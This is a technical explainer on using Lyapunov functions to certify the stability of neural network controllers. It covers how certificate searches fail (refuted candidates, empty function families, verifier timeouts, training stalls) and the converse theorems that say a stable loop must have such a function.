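# What a failed search for a Lyapunov function shows about a neural controller

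## What does a Lyapunov function prove about a neural controller?

A Lyapunov function is a mathematical certificate that a system settles at a chosen resting state. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the idea in his 1892 thesis on the stability of motion, and it drew wide interest during the Cold War, when engineers found that it suited aerospace guidance systems. The function behaves like energy in a machine with friction. If a quantity is positive everywhere except at the resting state, and it keeps falling while the system moves, the system has to end up at rest. Any function with those properties will do, whether or not it represents physical energy, so the method is very general but the search for a function is open-ended.

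Controllers that need a stability certificate are now often neural networks. Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error to collect reward. The resulting controllers work well in simulation but come with no proof that they always will, so researchers look for a Lyapunov function for the trained network. Often they find none, and it is unclear whether the controller is unstable or is stable but the search was too weak.

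A pendulum with a motor at its pivot is the usual test case. The task is to swing the pendulum up and hold it upright. The state $x$ consists of the angle and the angular velocity, and the controller, or policy, is a function $\pi$ that maps the state to a motor torque. In the version that Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, used, gravity pulls with a torque of up to 10 and the motor delivers at most 2. The motor cannot simply lift the pendulum, so a successful policy has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, write such a torque-limited policy as

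$$\pi(x) = \text{clamp}\big(\phi(x) - \phi(x^*) + u^*,\; u_{\text{lo}},\; u_{\text{up}}\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the network, $x^*$ the goal state and $u^*$ the action that holds the system there. The subtraction guarantees the right action at the goal, and the clamp cuts every output to what the motor can deliver.

If $f$ describes the plant (the pendulum and its motor), then plant and policy together form one system that runs without outside input:

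$$x^+ = f(x, \pi(x)) = g(x).$$

Here $x^+$ is the state one time step later. The continuous-time form of this closed loop is $\dot{x} = f(x, \pi(x))$, where $\dot{x}$ is the state's rate of change. After training, the controller is fixed, so each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory. Stability is a property of $g$ near the goal, which the rest of this section puts at the origin, so $g(0) = 0$.

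### Stable and unstable

The standard definitions, which Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, set out for systems that move in steps, come down to these:

- The goal is *stable* if, for every distance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that every trajectory starting within $\delta$ of the goal stays within $\varepsilon$ of it forever.
- It is *attractive* if every trajectory that starts close enough converges to it.
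- It is *asymptotically stable* if it is both stable and attractive.
- It is *exponentially stable* if, in addition, the distance shrinks at a guaranteed rate: $\|x(t)\| \le k\,\|x(0)\|\,e^{-\lambda t}$ for some positive $k$ and $\lambda$ and all starts near the goal.
- It is *unstable* if it is not stable.

A goal state is unstable if there is some fixed distance such that, however close to the goal the system starts, some trajectory gets that far away. The state doesn't have to go off to infinity, though people often read the term that way. In the Van der Pol oscillator, a textbook electrical circuit, the origin is unstable, yet trajectories that start near it spiral outward to a closed orbit and circle there forever. Similarly, if a policy lets the tiniest nudge from upright grow into a permanent three-degree wobble, the pendulum's upright state is unstable, even though an onlooker would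 probably call the pendulum balanced.

Convergence does not imply stability either. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives an example in polar coordinates: $\dot{r} = r(1-r)$, $\dot{\theta} = \sin^2(\theta/2)$. Every trajectory except the one that stays at the origin converges to the point $r = 1$, $\theta = 0$. But the angle never decreases, so a state that starts slightly past this point must travel all the way round the circle to return, however close it starts. The point is therefore unstable, and someone who checked only the final states of simulations would miss this.

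### Why a falling function forces convergence

Lyapunov's theorem, in the form that matters here, needs a region around the goal and a continuous function $V$ on it with

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; V(g(x)) < V(x) \;\text{ for every other } x \text{ in the region.}$$

If such a $V$ exists, the goal is asymptotically stable. In continuous time the decrease condition becomes $\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) < 0$, which means $V$ decreases along the direction of motion.

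The proof has two halves, and neither requires solving for a trajectory. The first shows that trajectories starting close to the goal stay close to it. Given a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the goal, inside the region, there is a smaller ball from which one step cannot leave the larger one, because $g$ is continuous and leaves the goal in place. On the shell between the two balls $V$ is positive, so it has a smallest value $\alpha > 0$ there. If a trajectory starts in the inner ball with $V < \alpha$, as it does from any state close enough to the goal, the next state lies in the larger ball and still has $V < \alpha$, so it cannot lie in the shell. It must be in the inner ball, and the same argument applies to the step after that.

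$V$ keeps falling along the trajectory and cannot go below zero, so its values approach some limit $c \ge 0$. If $c$ were positive, the trajectory would stay in the set of states where $V \ge c$, which is closed and bounded and excludes the goal. On that set the drop per step, $V(x) - V(g(x))$, is continuous and positive, so it is always at least some fixed $d > 0$. Repeated drops of at least $d$ would eventually push $V$ below zero, which is impossible. So $c = 0$, and the trajectory converges to the goal because that is the only state where $V = 0$.

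It matters whether the function strictly decreases, as a hanging pendulum with friction shows. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, computes the rate of change of the pendulum's mechanical energy as $-b\dot\theta^2$, where $b$ is the damping and $\dot\theta$ the angular velocity. This rate is negative while the pendulum moves and zero for an instant at the top of each swing, so the energy does not strictly decrease even though the pendulum comes to rest. Proving that it comes to rest also takes LaSalle's invariance principle, which applies because the pendulum cannot stay at zero velocity unless it is at an equilibrium, so its energy soon starts falling again. Dahleh and colleagues, like many textbooks, also use the name Lyapunov function for functions that never rise. Here it refers only to functions that strictly fall.

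Most people check a slightly stronger condition, $V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)$ for a small constant $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, $V$ drops to a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps.

### Which starting states the certificate covers

Asymptotic stability is a claim about states near the goal, which might mean only those within a hundredth of a degree. The region of attraction is more useful to know. It is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the goal. A Lyapunov function proves that certain states belong to this region, but not necessarily every state where the decrease condition holds.

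Suppose the check covered the square $[-1,1]^2$ and $V = x_1^2 + 100x_2^2$. A step from $(0.9, 0.9)$ to $(1.1, 0.5)$ cuts $V$ from about 82 to about 26, as required, but takes the state out of the square and into a region the check did not cover. Sublevel sets, the sets of states with $V(x) \le \rho$ for some number $\rho$, avoid this problem. If a sublevel set fits inside the checked region, a trajectory that starts in it can never leave, because leaving would require $V$ to rise. Every state in it then belongs to the region of attraction.

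Tedrake works through the one-dimensional system $\dot{x} = -x + x^3$ with $V = x^2/2$. The rate of change of $V$ is $-x^2 + x^4$, which is negative for $0 < |x| < 1$ and positive for $|x| > 1$. The certificate therefore covers the interval $(-1, 1)$, which in this example is the whole region of attraction, because states with $|x| > 1$ diverge.

A Lyapunov certificate usually covers less than the true region of attraction. Yang and colleagues consider the planar loop $x^+ = 0.9x$, which converges from every state, so its region of attraction is the entire plane. If one checks $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$, the largest sublevel set that fits is the unit disc, which covers 79% of the square. They show that the same $V$ can certify the full square if one also checks that the next state stays inside it. Under their condition, every state $x$ in the square must either have $V(x)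 \ge \rho$, which puts it outside the certified set, or have both a sufficient decrease in $V$ and a next state in the square. When they applied this check to pendulum and path-following networks already trained by other researchers, the certified sets grew, although neither the policies nor the Lyapunov functions had changed.

So the size of a certified set reflects the check as well as the policy, and a state outside it may converge perfectly well. This matters a great deal for the pendulum. Long and colleagues note that earlier certificates typically covered only small neighbourhoods of the upright position and left out the swing-up. (The literature can mislead here, since some authors call any certified sublevel set "a region of attraction". In this report the term always means the full set, of which a certificate covers an inner part.)

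### How the search usually runs

Nobody has a general recipe for writing down $V$, so researchers search for it by computer. The pattern that most neural work follows comes from Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. The candidate $V$ is itself a neural network. One program, the learner, samples states and adjusts the weights of $V$ to reduce the average violation

$$\max(0, -V(x)) + \max(0, \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x, \pi(x))) + V(0)^2.$$

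This is zero when the sampled states satisfy all the conditions. That is not yet a proof, because the conditions can fail at states between the samples. A second program, the verifier, searches the whole region for any state where $V \le 0$ or where $V$ fails to fall. If it finds one, the learner tries again with that state added to the samples. If it proves that none exists, the candidate is a Lyapunov function and the search ends. Chang and colleagues let the learner adjust the policy as well as $V$, but when the policy is fixed, the learner can change only $V$.

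The verifier can also fail to reach an answer. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used verifier that returns "verified", "falsified" or, if it runs out of time, "unknown". Such checks are now routine enough that *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes one as a benchmark, for a neural controller of a simplified drone.

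A state that violates the Lyapunov conditions refutes the candidate function but doesn't show that the policy is unstable. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives the example $\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2$, $\dot{x}_2 = -x_2$, which can be solved by hand to show that every trajectory converges to the origin. The paper's early candidate, a network with eight neurons, splits the domain into sixteen pieces, and the verifier finds violations in ten of them. The system is also not easy to certify. From $(1, 10)$, $x_1$ climbs to about 810 before it returns to zero, and a Lyapunov function on a region that contains this trajectory must decrease along all of it.

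Even a successful search may not prove that the controller is stable in the strict sense. Close to the goal, $V$ and its decrease both approach zero, and numerical solvers can't reliably distinguish a tiny decrease from none, so Chang and colleagues leave out a small ball around the goal. In continuous time, Li and colleagues check only a ring $c_1 \le V(x) \le c_2$, together with a condition that keeps trajectories inside the box. That proves that trajectories from the outer set reach the inner one and stay there, but they could keep moving slightly inside it and never settle at the goal. The competition benchmark also uses rings, and its drone dynamics are a neural network trained to imitate the real equations, so a proof there applies to the network, not to those equations. These gaps may not matter for most engineering purposes, but they do matter for proving that the goal is asymptotically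 stable.

### Uncertified, uncertifiable and unstable

It is easy to slide between three descriptions of a policy that has no certificate.

A policy is uncertified if nobody has yet found a Lyapunov function for it. This describes the state of the search, which can change with a better learner or a longer time budget.

A policy is uncertifiable if no Lyapunov function exists in a stated family of functions on a stated region. Yarbrough and colleagues use neural networks because their system has no polynomial Lyapunov function, which makes it uncertifiable within the polynomials. Tedrake's one-dimensional example is uncertifiable on $[-2, 2]$ in every family, because a state that starts at $x = 1$ stays there, so no function of the state can decrease at that point. On $(-1, 1)$, the function $x^2/2$ certifies the example. The goal is asymptotically stable in both examples.

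Whether a closed loop is unstable doesn't depend on any search for a Lyapunov function. By Lyapunov's theorem, an unstable goal has no Lyapunov function in any family on any region around it. Converse theorems show that a stable loop must have one, but only under certain conditions.

Finding a Lyapunov function therefore proves that the closed loop is stable, while failing to find one leaves the question open. Long and colleagues give an example from earlier work in which stability is easy to check. The plant is $x^+ = 2x + u$, which doubles its state at every step without control. The policy minimises the total of $x^2 + u^2$ over time, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A small $\gamma$ gives little weight to the future, so the policy corrects too weakly. The closed loop is stable exactly when $\gamma > 1/3$, but a standard method that builds a quadratic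 Lyapunov function from the policy's own cost function succeeds only when $\gamma > 0.8090$.

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the formula gives a closed loop of about $x^+ = 0.72x$, which is stable, and a one-line calculation confirms that $V = x^2$ is a Lyapunov function. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the loop is about $x^+ = 1.08x$, which diverges. The method returns no certificate in either case.

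## What exactly has failed when a search finds no Lyapunov function?

A search can end without a certificate in four ways:

- The verifier finds a state where the candidate breaks the Lyapunov conditions. This refutes one function.
- The violating states collected so far rule out every function in the family at once. This proves that the family has no Lyapunov function for the policy on the chosen region.
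- The verifier runs out of time, or its estimates are too rough to decide. The candidate may well be a Lyapunov function.
- Training stalls, so the learner never produces a candidate that passes. This proves nothing about the family.

None of these outcomes proves that the policy is unstable.

### A refuted candidate

The squared distance to the goal is the obvious first candidate, and it can fail on a loop that is plainly stable. Take

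$$x^+ = Ax, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Neural controllers can also produce linear loops like this. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$, and are therefore piecewise linear. If the plant is linear and the goal lies inside one of the linear pieces, the closed loop is exactly linear near the goal.

A linear loop is asymptotically stable exactly when all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, and here both are 0.5. But from the state $(0,1)$ the next state is $(2, 0.5)$, so the squared length rises from 1 to 4.25. After $n$ steps the state is $0.5^n(4n, 1)$, which grows at first because of the factor $4n$ and then shrinks towards zero because $0.5^n$ decays faster than $4n$ grows. The squared lengths are 1, 4.25, 4.06, 2.27, 1.00, 0.39 and so on. The candidate $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ therefore fails at $(0,1)$, even though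 the loop converges.

To find a function that works, look for $V(x) = x^\top P x$, with $P$ a symmetric matrix, and require $V$ to fall at every step by exactly the squared length of the current state. That gives the equation $A^\top P A - P = -I$, which for this $A$ amounts to

$$p_{11} = 1 + 0.25\,p_{11}, \qquad p_{12} = p_{11} + 0.25\,p_{12}, \qquad p_{22} = 1 + 4p_{11} + 2p_{12} + 0.25\,p_{22}.$$

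Solving these in order gives

$$P \approx \begin{bmatrix} 1.33 & 1.78 \\ 1.78 & 13.19 \end{bmatrix}.$$

At $(0,1)$ this $V$ is 13.19, and at the next state, $(2, 0.5)$, it is 12.19, so it falls by 1, as required, on the same step that ruled out the squared length. The value 13.19 is the sum of all the squared lengths along the trajectory, $1 + 4.25 + 4.06 + \dots$, so $V$ is already high at a state that is about to move away from the origin. Other functions also work, such as $x_1^2 + 8x_2^2$, which falls from 8 to 6 on the same step and decreases everywhere else too.

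Checking a refutation is worthwhile and takes only one step of the loop from the state in question. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool called Agate reported eight violations on the Lyapunov benchmark, and the organisers scored all eight as wrong. Agate's developer traced invalid violating states to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out.

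Rounding errors can also make some reported violations unreliable. Earlier editions of the competition accepted violations within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a violation of it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers reran every reported state, and a violation that appeared only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ no longer counted against another tool's proof. Lyapunov conditions are especially prone to this problem because the decrease shrinks to zero at the goal.

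### How a whole family turns out to be empty

Write a general quadratic as $V(x) = p_{11}x_1^2 + 2p_{12}x_1x_2 + p_{22}x_2^2$. If $V$ is to fall on the step from $(0,1)$ to $(2,0.5)$, its coefficients must satisfy

$$4p_{11} + 2p_{12} - 0.75\,p_{22} < 0.$$

The state and its successor are known, so the inequality is linear in the unknown coefficients. How much it rules out depends on the family. If the family consists of positive multiples of the squared length, then $p_{11} = p_{22}$ and $p_{12} = 0$, which makes the inequality impossible, so this one state rules out the whole family. If the family consists of all quadratics, the inequality rules out only those that put too little weight on $x_2$.

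Several states together can rule out every quadratic Lyapunov function. Suppose a nonlinear loop moves $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and $(0,2)$ to $(2,0)$. A decrease on the first step requires $p_{22} < p_{11}$, and a decrease on the second requires $4p_{11} < 4p_{22}$, so no quadratic satisfies both. The loop may still be stable, because if $(0,1)$ and $(2,0)$ both move straight to the goal, both trajectories arrive after two steps.

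In general, if the states $x_1, \dots, x_N$ rule out every quadratic, there are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, not all zero, for which the matrix

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \big( g(x_i)g(x_i)^\top - x_i x_i^\top \big)$$

has no negative eigenvalue. For any positive definite $P$, the weighted sum of the changes in $V$ is then at least zero, so $V$ fails to fall at one or more of the states. The states and weights form a short proof that anyone can check without rerunning the search.

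Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, turned this idea into a search method. They assume that the policy is a ReLU network and that the plant is piecewise affine, meaning that it follows one of finitely many linear rules (plus a constant) depending on the state. Their cutting-plane method starts with all quadratic functions and removes the ones that cannot work.

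1. Multiplying $V$ by a positive constant changes nothing, so the learner considers only matrices $P$ between $0$ and the identity $I$. It first proposes $P = \tfrac12 I$, which is half the squared length.
2. The verifier searches the region for the state where $V$ rises most, or falls least, in one step. If $V$ falls even there, the candidate is a Lyapunov function and the search ends.
3. Otherwise that state adds one linear inequality on $P$. The inequality excludes the current candidate, and usually many others, but never a valid Lyapunov function, because a valid one has to fall at that state too.
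4. The learner proposes a new candidate from the middle of what remains, and the verifier checks it.
5. If nothing remains, no quadratic Lyapunov function exists for this loop on this region.

Step 5 is a proof because of step 3. At every stage the remaining set contains all the valid functions, along with others that the search has not yet refuted, so if the remaining set is empty, there are no valid functions.

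The "middle" in step 4 is the analytic centre, the matrix $P$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{i} \log\!\big(V(x_i) - V(g(x_i))\big) - \log\det(I - P) - \log\det P,$$

where the sum runs over the violating states found so far. Each logarithm grows without limit as $P$ approaches a boundary, so the minimiser stays well away from all of them. Cutting through a central point removes a large part of the remaining set, whereas a cut near the edge might remove only a sliver. The problem is also convex, so the learner can't get stuck at a solution that is merely the best one nearby.

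The verifier has to handle the network exactly, and it does so with on/off variables. Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU unit always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $h$. Then its output $y$ satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le z - l(1-t), \qquad y \le h\,t, \qquad t \in \{0, 1\}.$$

These constraints force $y = z$ when $t = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $t = 0$. Similar variables select the plant's current rule. The question becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a commercial solver can find its global optimum. Solving time can grow steeply with the number of units, since a network with 30 units has up to $2^{30}$ on/off patterns, about a billion. The solver rules out most of them in groups, without checking each one.

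Chen and colleagues, like others, exclude a small box around the goal from this check. This leaves no gap in their case, because the loop is exactly linear inside the box and its eigenvalues determine whether it is stable. A quadratic $V$ that falls everywhere on the edge of the box also falls everywhere inside, because in a linear loop halving the state divides the change in $V$ by four and keeps its sign.

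### When the cutting stops

The method's guarantee covers only one of the two cases. It applies if the set of valid matrices $P$ contains a ball of radius $r$, which means that some valid function stays valid when its coefficients change slightly. The method then finds a Lyapunov function after a number of candidates at most proportional to $n^3/r^2$, where $n$ is the number of state variables. If the valid set is very thin, $r$ is very small and the bound is very large.

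There is no such bound when the family is empty. The method may reach an empty set quickly, but the theorem does not rule out a run in which the remaining set keeps shrinking and never vanishes. Because $r$ is also unknown in advance, no fixed number of failed candidates proves that the family is empty. A run of $k$ failed candidates proves only that the valid set contains no ball of radius much larger than $\sqrt{n^3/k}$. After a long failed run, any quadratic certificate that exists must therefore be one that some small change would make invalid.

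Chen and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator, a standard model of an object that the controller pushes along a line. In their version, the state grows if the controller does nothing. They built a model predictive controller, which plans 20 steps ahead at every step, and trained a ReLU network with three layers of ten units to imitate it at 650 sampled states. They took the original controller's region of attraction as a reference and scaled it up and down to find the largest version on which the method could certify the network.

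Besides quadratics, the search also covered a richer family, $V(x) = \begin{bmatrix} x \\ g(x) \end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\! P \begin{bmatrix} x \\ g(x) \end{bmatrix}$, which depends on the next state as well as the current one. Because $g$ is piecewise linear near the goal and piecewise affine elsewhere, these functions are piecewise quadratic. They are still linear in $P$, so the same method applies. A second test used a pendulum next to an elastic wall, with a network of two layers of 20 units.

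| System | Family | Largest scale factor | Candidates tried | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Quadratic | 0.89 | 10 | 9.8 s |
| Double integrator | Piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 5 | 51.4 s |
| Pendulum with wall | Quadratic | 0.81 | 10 | 9.9 s |
| Pendulum with wall | Piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 9 | 124.2 s |

Both rows for each system use the same network. So when the quadratic search failed on, say, 95% of the double integrator's reference region, the policy wasn't the cause, because a function from the other family certified it there. Chen and colleagues do not report how the runs above 0.89 ended. Those runs may have reached an empty set, which would prove that no quadratic works at that size, or they may have stopped without an answer.

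A scale factor of 1.00 means that $V$ falls throughout the reference region, but the certificate covers only the states in a sublevel set that fits inside that region. The numerical margins are also thin. In the successful quadratic run on the double integrator, the smallest decrease outside the excluded box was about $7 \times 10^{-7}$, far below the $10^{-4}$ tolerance that the competition organisers use for borderline violations.

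Whether a family contains a valid Lyapunov function also depends on the exact conditions the search imposes. Chen and colleagues require $V$ to decrease on the whole region, including corners outside every sublevel set that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues criticise earlier work on neural certificates for this requirement and drop it from their own condition. A quadratic that violates the requirement only in a corner could still certify a useful set of states. If some trajectory stays in the region forever without converging to the goal, for example at a second resting state, no family contains a valid function for that region, however stable the goal is.

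### When the verifier gives up

Exact optimisation becomes too slow for larger networks and doesn't handle general nonlinear plants, so many verifiers instead compute a lower bound on the decrease in $V$ over a whole box of states. If the bound is positive, they have proved the condition on that box. If it is negative, either $V$ rises somewhere in the box or the bound is too loose.

Bounds can be loose even for a system as simple as $x^+ = 0.9x$ with $V = x^2$. For states between 0.5 and 1, the true decrease in $V$ is $0.19x^2$, which is at least 0.0475. The crudest method bounds $V$ separately before and after the step. $V$ is at least 0.25 before the step and at most 0.81 after it, so the decrease is at least $-0.56$. This bound is correct but too loose to show that $V$ decreases, because it combines the smallest current state with the largest next state, and these can't occur together.

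The remedy is to split the interval. This method succeeds on any piece whose lower end is more than 0.9 times its upper end, so covering the states from 1 down to 0.01 takes about 44 pieces, and each further factor of ten takes about 22 more. The pieces never reach zero, which is one reason verifiers leave out a neighbourhood of the goal. Each additional state variable multiplies the number of boxes.

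Yang and colleagues used a much less crude verifier, α,β-CROWN. It passes linear bounds through the network, which preserves part of the link between the current state and the next one, and it processes many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. It still computes bounds, accepts the boxes that pass, splits the rest and repeats. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the goal, where the decrease is close to zero and the bounds must be tightest. If time runs out with some boxes undecided, the verifier returns "unknown".

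The verification competition gives some evidence of how often this happens with a valid function. The team behind α,β-CROWN contributed a Lyapunov benchmark to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), with the equations of a simplified drone and time limits of 100 or 200 seconds per problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an easier version, in which a small ReLU network replaces the drone's equations. The 2026 competition reused this version, which has 80 problems with about 27 seconds for each. The controller, the Lyapunov function and the drone model together have only 275 parameters.

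| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 71 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 72 |

PyRAT came third overall in the main track of the competition, but on this benchmark it proved none of the 68 true statements. A researcher who used only PyRAT would have had 72 undecided problems, although other software could prove 68 of them in under half a minute each. NeuralSAT is missing from the results even though its team entered the whole main track, and the organisers leave out any tool that timed out on every problem.

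PyRAT and NNV did find most of the real violations. One bad state is enough to refute a candidate, whereas a proof must cover every state in the region. About 95% of the undecided problems here turned out to be valid, but that doesn't show that a candidate with no proof and no known violation is probably valid in general. The figure depends on how the α,β-CROWN team built the benchmark, which used a controller and a Lyapunov function that researchers had trained together, with a method designed to make them easy to verify. The proportion could be very different for a policy trained only to collect reward and a candidate fitted afterwards.

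Verifiers are also improving quickly, so a result of "unknown" can soon become "proved". Researchers at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding tool, and it matched the long-established α,β-CROWN on every problem in this benchmark. An old "unknown" is therefore worth rerunning with a current verifier before changing the candidate, let alone the policy.

### When training stalls

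A search may also fail because the learner never finds a candidate worth checking. This happens mainly when $V$ is a neural network. When $V$ is quadratic, the constraints are linear in its coefficients, but a network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights. The learner adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the average violation, and it can get stuck at weights that no small step improves, even if better weights exist elsewhere.

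A different kind of stall leaves the average violation at zero. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses it for continuous-time methods that train the policy and $V$ together. In continuous time, $V$ can't fall at a state where its gradient $\nabla V$ is zero, so a valid Lyapunov function can have a zero gradient only at the goal. Ordinary networks don't enforce this, so $V$ may have extra dips and bumps partway through training.

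One of their illustrations is $V(x) = x^2 + \sin^2(\pi x)$, with one state variable. This function is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, but it has a bump near $x = 0.56$ and a dip near $x = 0.90$. Training penalises only states where $V$ rises, so the policy learns to push the state downhill on the current $V$. From $x = 1$ the state then slides to 0.90 and stays there, short of the goal. Because $V$ never rises anywhere, the average violation is exactly zero and training changes no weights, even though the candidate violates the strict decrease condition at the dip. With a finite set of sampled states, this can happen even if the state comes to rest slightly away from the dip.

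Common remedies are to demand a minimum rate of decrease, to search actively for violating states, or to simulate trajectories during training. Zhong and colleagues argue that these reduce the problem without removing it. They tested two existing methods, each on a two-variable system designed to provoke the failure. In both cases $V$ developed several minima, and simulated trajectories followed $V$ downhill but did not settle at the goal. They then replaced only the network for $V$ with their own design, PolarNet, which has exactly one point of zero gradient whatever its weights. With that change, training produced a policy that reached the goal. These experiments show that the stall can occur but don't measure how common it is in ordinary problems.

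This stall is much less of a threat for a fixed policy, because the learner can't adapt the motion to fit a dip in $V$. A converging loop must keep moving everywhere except at the goal. If the fixed loop keeps moving at the bottom of the dip, it has to climb out on the far side. $V$ rises there, so samples near the dip will show a violation. Zhong and colleagues themselves claim no clear advantage for PolarNet in certifying an existing system.

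The remaining failure for a fixed policy is the more ordinary stall, in which the average violation stops falling before it reaches zero. A larger network, new starting weights or more samples may get past it. To prove from such a stall that the family contains no Lyapunov function, someone would have to show that no choice of weights satisfies the collected constraints. Solving the learner's convex problem settles this for quadratics, but a network would require a global search over all the weights, which training by small steps does not perform.

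## Must a stable closed loop have a Lyapunov function?

For most loops with neural controllers, converse theorems guarantee that a stable loop has a Lyapunov function, which is the reverse of Lyapunov's own theorem. The main result is that if the goal is asymptotically stable and the closed-loop map $g$ is continuous, a Lyapunov function exists, and it covers the whole region of attraction. Without this guarantee, a failed search would be little evidence about stability, however good the search was, because a stable loop might have no Lyapunov function to find.

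### Linear loops

Lyapunov proved the linear case himself. Kellett (2015) gives the modern statement for $\dot{x} = Ax$ in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*. For any symmetric matrix $Q$ that is positive definite, meaning that $x^\top Q x > 0$ for every nonzero $x$, the equation $A^\top P + PA = -Q$ has a positive definite solution $P$ if and only if the goal is asymptotically stable. In that case, $x^\top P x$ is a Lyapunov function. In discrete time, the equation is $A^\top P A - P = -Q$, and solving it with $Q = I$ gave the quadratic for the two-variable loop above.

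Because the theorem holds in both directions, failing to find a positive $P$ for a linear loop proves that the loop is not asymptotically stable. In one dimension, with $x^+ = ax$ and $Q = 1$, the equation gives $P = 1/(1-a^2)$. The discounted controller with $\gamma = 0.5$ led to a loop of about $x^+ = 0.72x$, for which $P \approx 2.1$. With $\gamma = 0.3$ the loop was about $x^+ = 1.08x$, and $P \approx -6$, so the goal is not asymptotically stable. This equation distinguishes the two loops, whereas the method based on the policy's cost function returned no certificate for either.

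For nonlinear loops, there is no such equation to solve over a small family of functions guaranteed to contain a Lyapunov function if the loop is stable. The converse theorems prove that a Lyapunov function exists, but not that it is a quadratic, a polynomial or a network of any given size.

### A Lyapunov function made from the trajectory

Write $\phi(k,x)$ for the state $k$ steps after $x$, so that $\phi(0,x) = x$ and $\phi(1,x) = g(x)$. Suppose that $g$ is continuous and the goal is exponentially stable, so there are positive constants $K$, $\lambda$ and $r$ with

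$$|\phi(k,x)| \le K|x|e^{-\lambda k} \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0 \text{ and } |x| < r.$$

The function

$$V(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} |\phi(k,x)|^2$$

adds up the squared distances to the goal along the whole trajectory from $x$. It is a Lyapunov function, for these reasons:

1. It is finite. By the exponential bound, $V(x) \le K^2|x|^2 \sum_k e^{-2\lambda k} = K^2|x|^2/(1-e^{-2\lambda})$.
2. It is positive. The first term is $|x|^2$, so $V(x) \ge |x|^2$, and $V(0) = 0$ because the trajectory from the goal stays there.
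3. It falls. The trajectory from $g(x)$ is the trajectory from $x$ with its first state missing, so $V(g(x)) = V(x) - |x|^2$.
4. It is continuous. Each term is continuous because $g$ is. The terms from $k = N$ onwards add up to at most $K^2r^2e^{-2\lambda N}/(1-e^{-2\lambda})$, whatever the starting state. The finite sums therefore approach $V$ uniformly, and a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous.

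For a linear loop, the sum equals $x^\top P x$ with $P = \sum_k (A^\top)^k A^k$. Bof and colleagues use this to prove the discrete-time linear theorem. The quadratic for the two-variable loop is such a sum.

$V$ is finite throughout the region of attraction, not only near the goal, and infinite everywhere else. A trajectory that converges enters the ball $|x| < r$ after finitely many steps, and the rest of its sum is finite. If a trajectory does not converge, its squared distances do not shrink to zero, so the sum is infinite. For example, if $x^+ = x^3$, then $V(x) = x^2 + x^6 + x^{18} + \dots$. This is about 0.27 at $x = 0.5$ and 3.5 at $x = 0.99$. At $x = 1$ the state never moves, so the sum is infinite.

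Near the goal, finitely many terms are enough. Bof and colleagues stop the sum after $N$ terms, which gives

$$V_N(g(x)) - V_N(x) = |\phi(N,x)|^2 - |x|^2.$$

This is negative whenever the state is closer to the goal after $N$ steps than at the start, which the exponential bound guarantees for any $N$ above $(\ln K)/\lambda$. Four terms are too few for the two-variable loop. For the state $(0,1)$, the squared length goes from 1 to 257/256 in four steps, so $V_4$ rises slightly. Five terms are enough, because after five steps every state has at most 63% of its starting length.

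### When the squares add up to infinity

An asymptotically stable loop can converge so slowly that the sum of squared distances to the goal is infinite. One example is $x^+ = x - x^3$. The function $x^2$ is a Lyapunov function for $|x| < \sqrt{2}$, since one step reduces it by $2x^4 - x^6$. But each step near the goal removes only a tiny fraction of the distance. From any start with $0 < |x| < 1$, the distance after $k$ steps is about $1/\sqrt{2k}$, so its square is about $1/(2k)$ and the sum diverges. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, give a continuous-time counterpart, $\dot{x} = -x^3$. Along a trajectory from $x \neq 0$, the integral of the squared distance is infinite, but the integral of the distance to the power $5/2$ is $2\sqrt{|x|}$.

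So the remedy is to add up $\alpha(|\phi(k,x)|)$, where $\alpha$ is flatter than the square near zero. In the discrete example, $\alpha(s) = 2s^4 - s^6$ makes the sum exactly $x^2$, because each term is the amount by which $x^2$ falls at that step. Similarly, on any converging loop, a Lyapunov function's drops along a trajectory add up to its starting value, so every Lyapunov function can be written as a trajectory sum.

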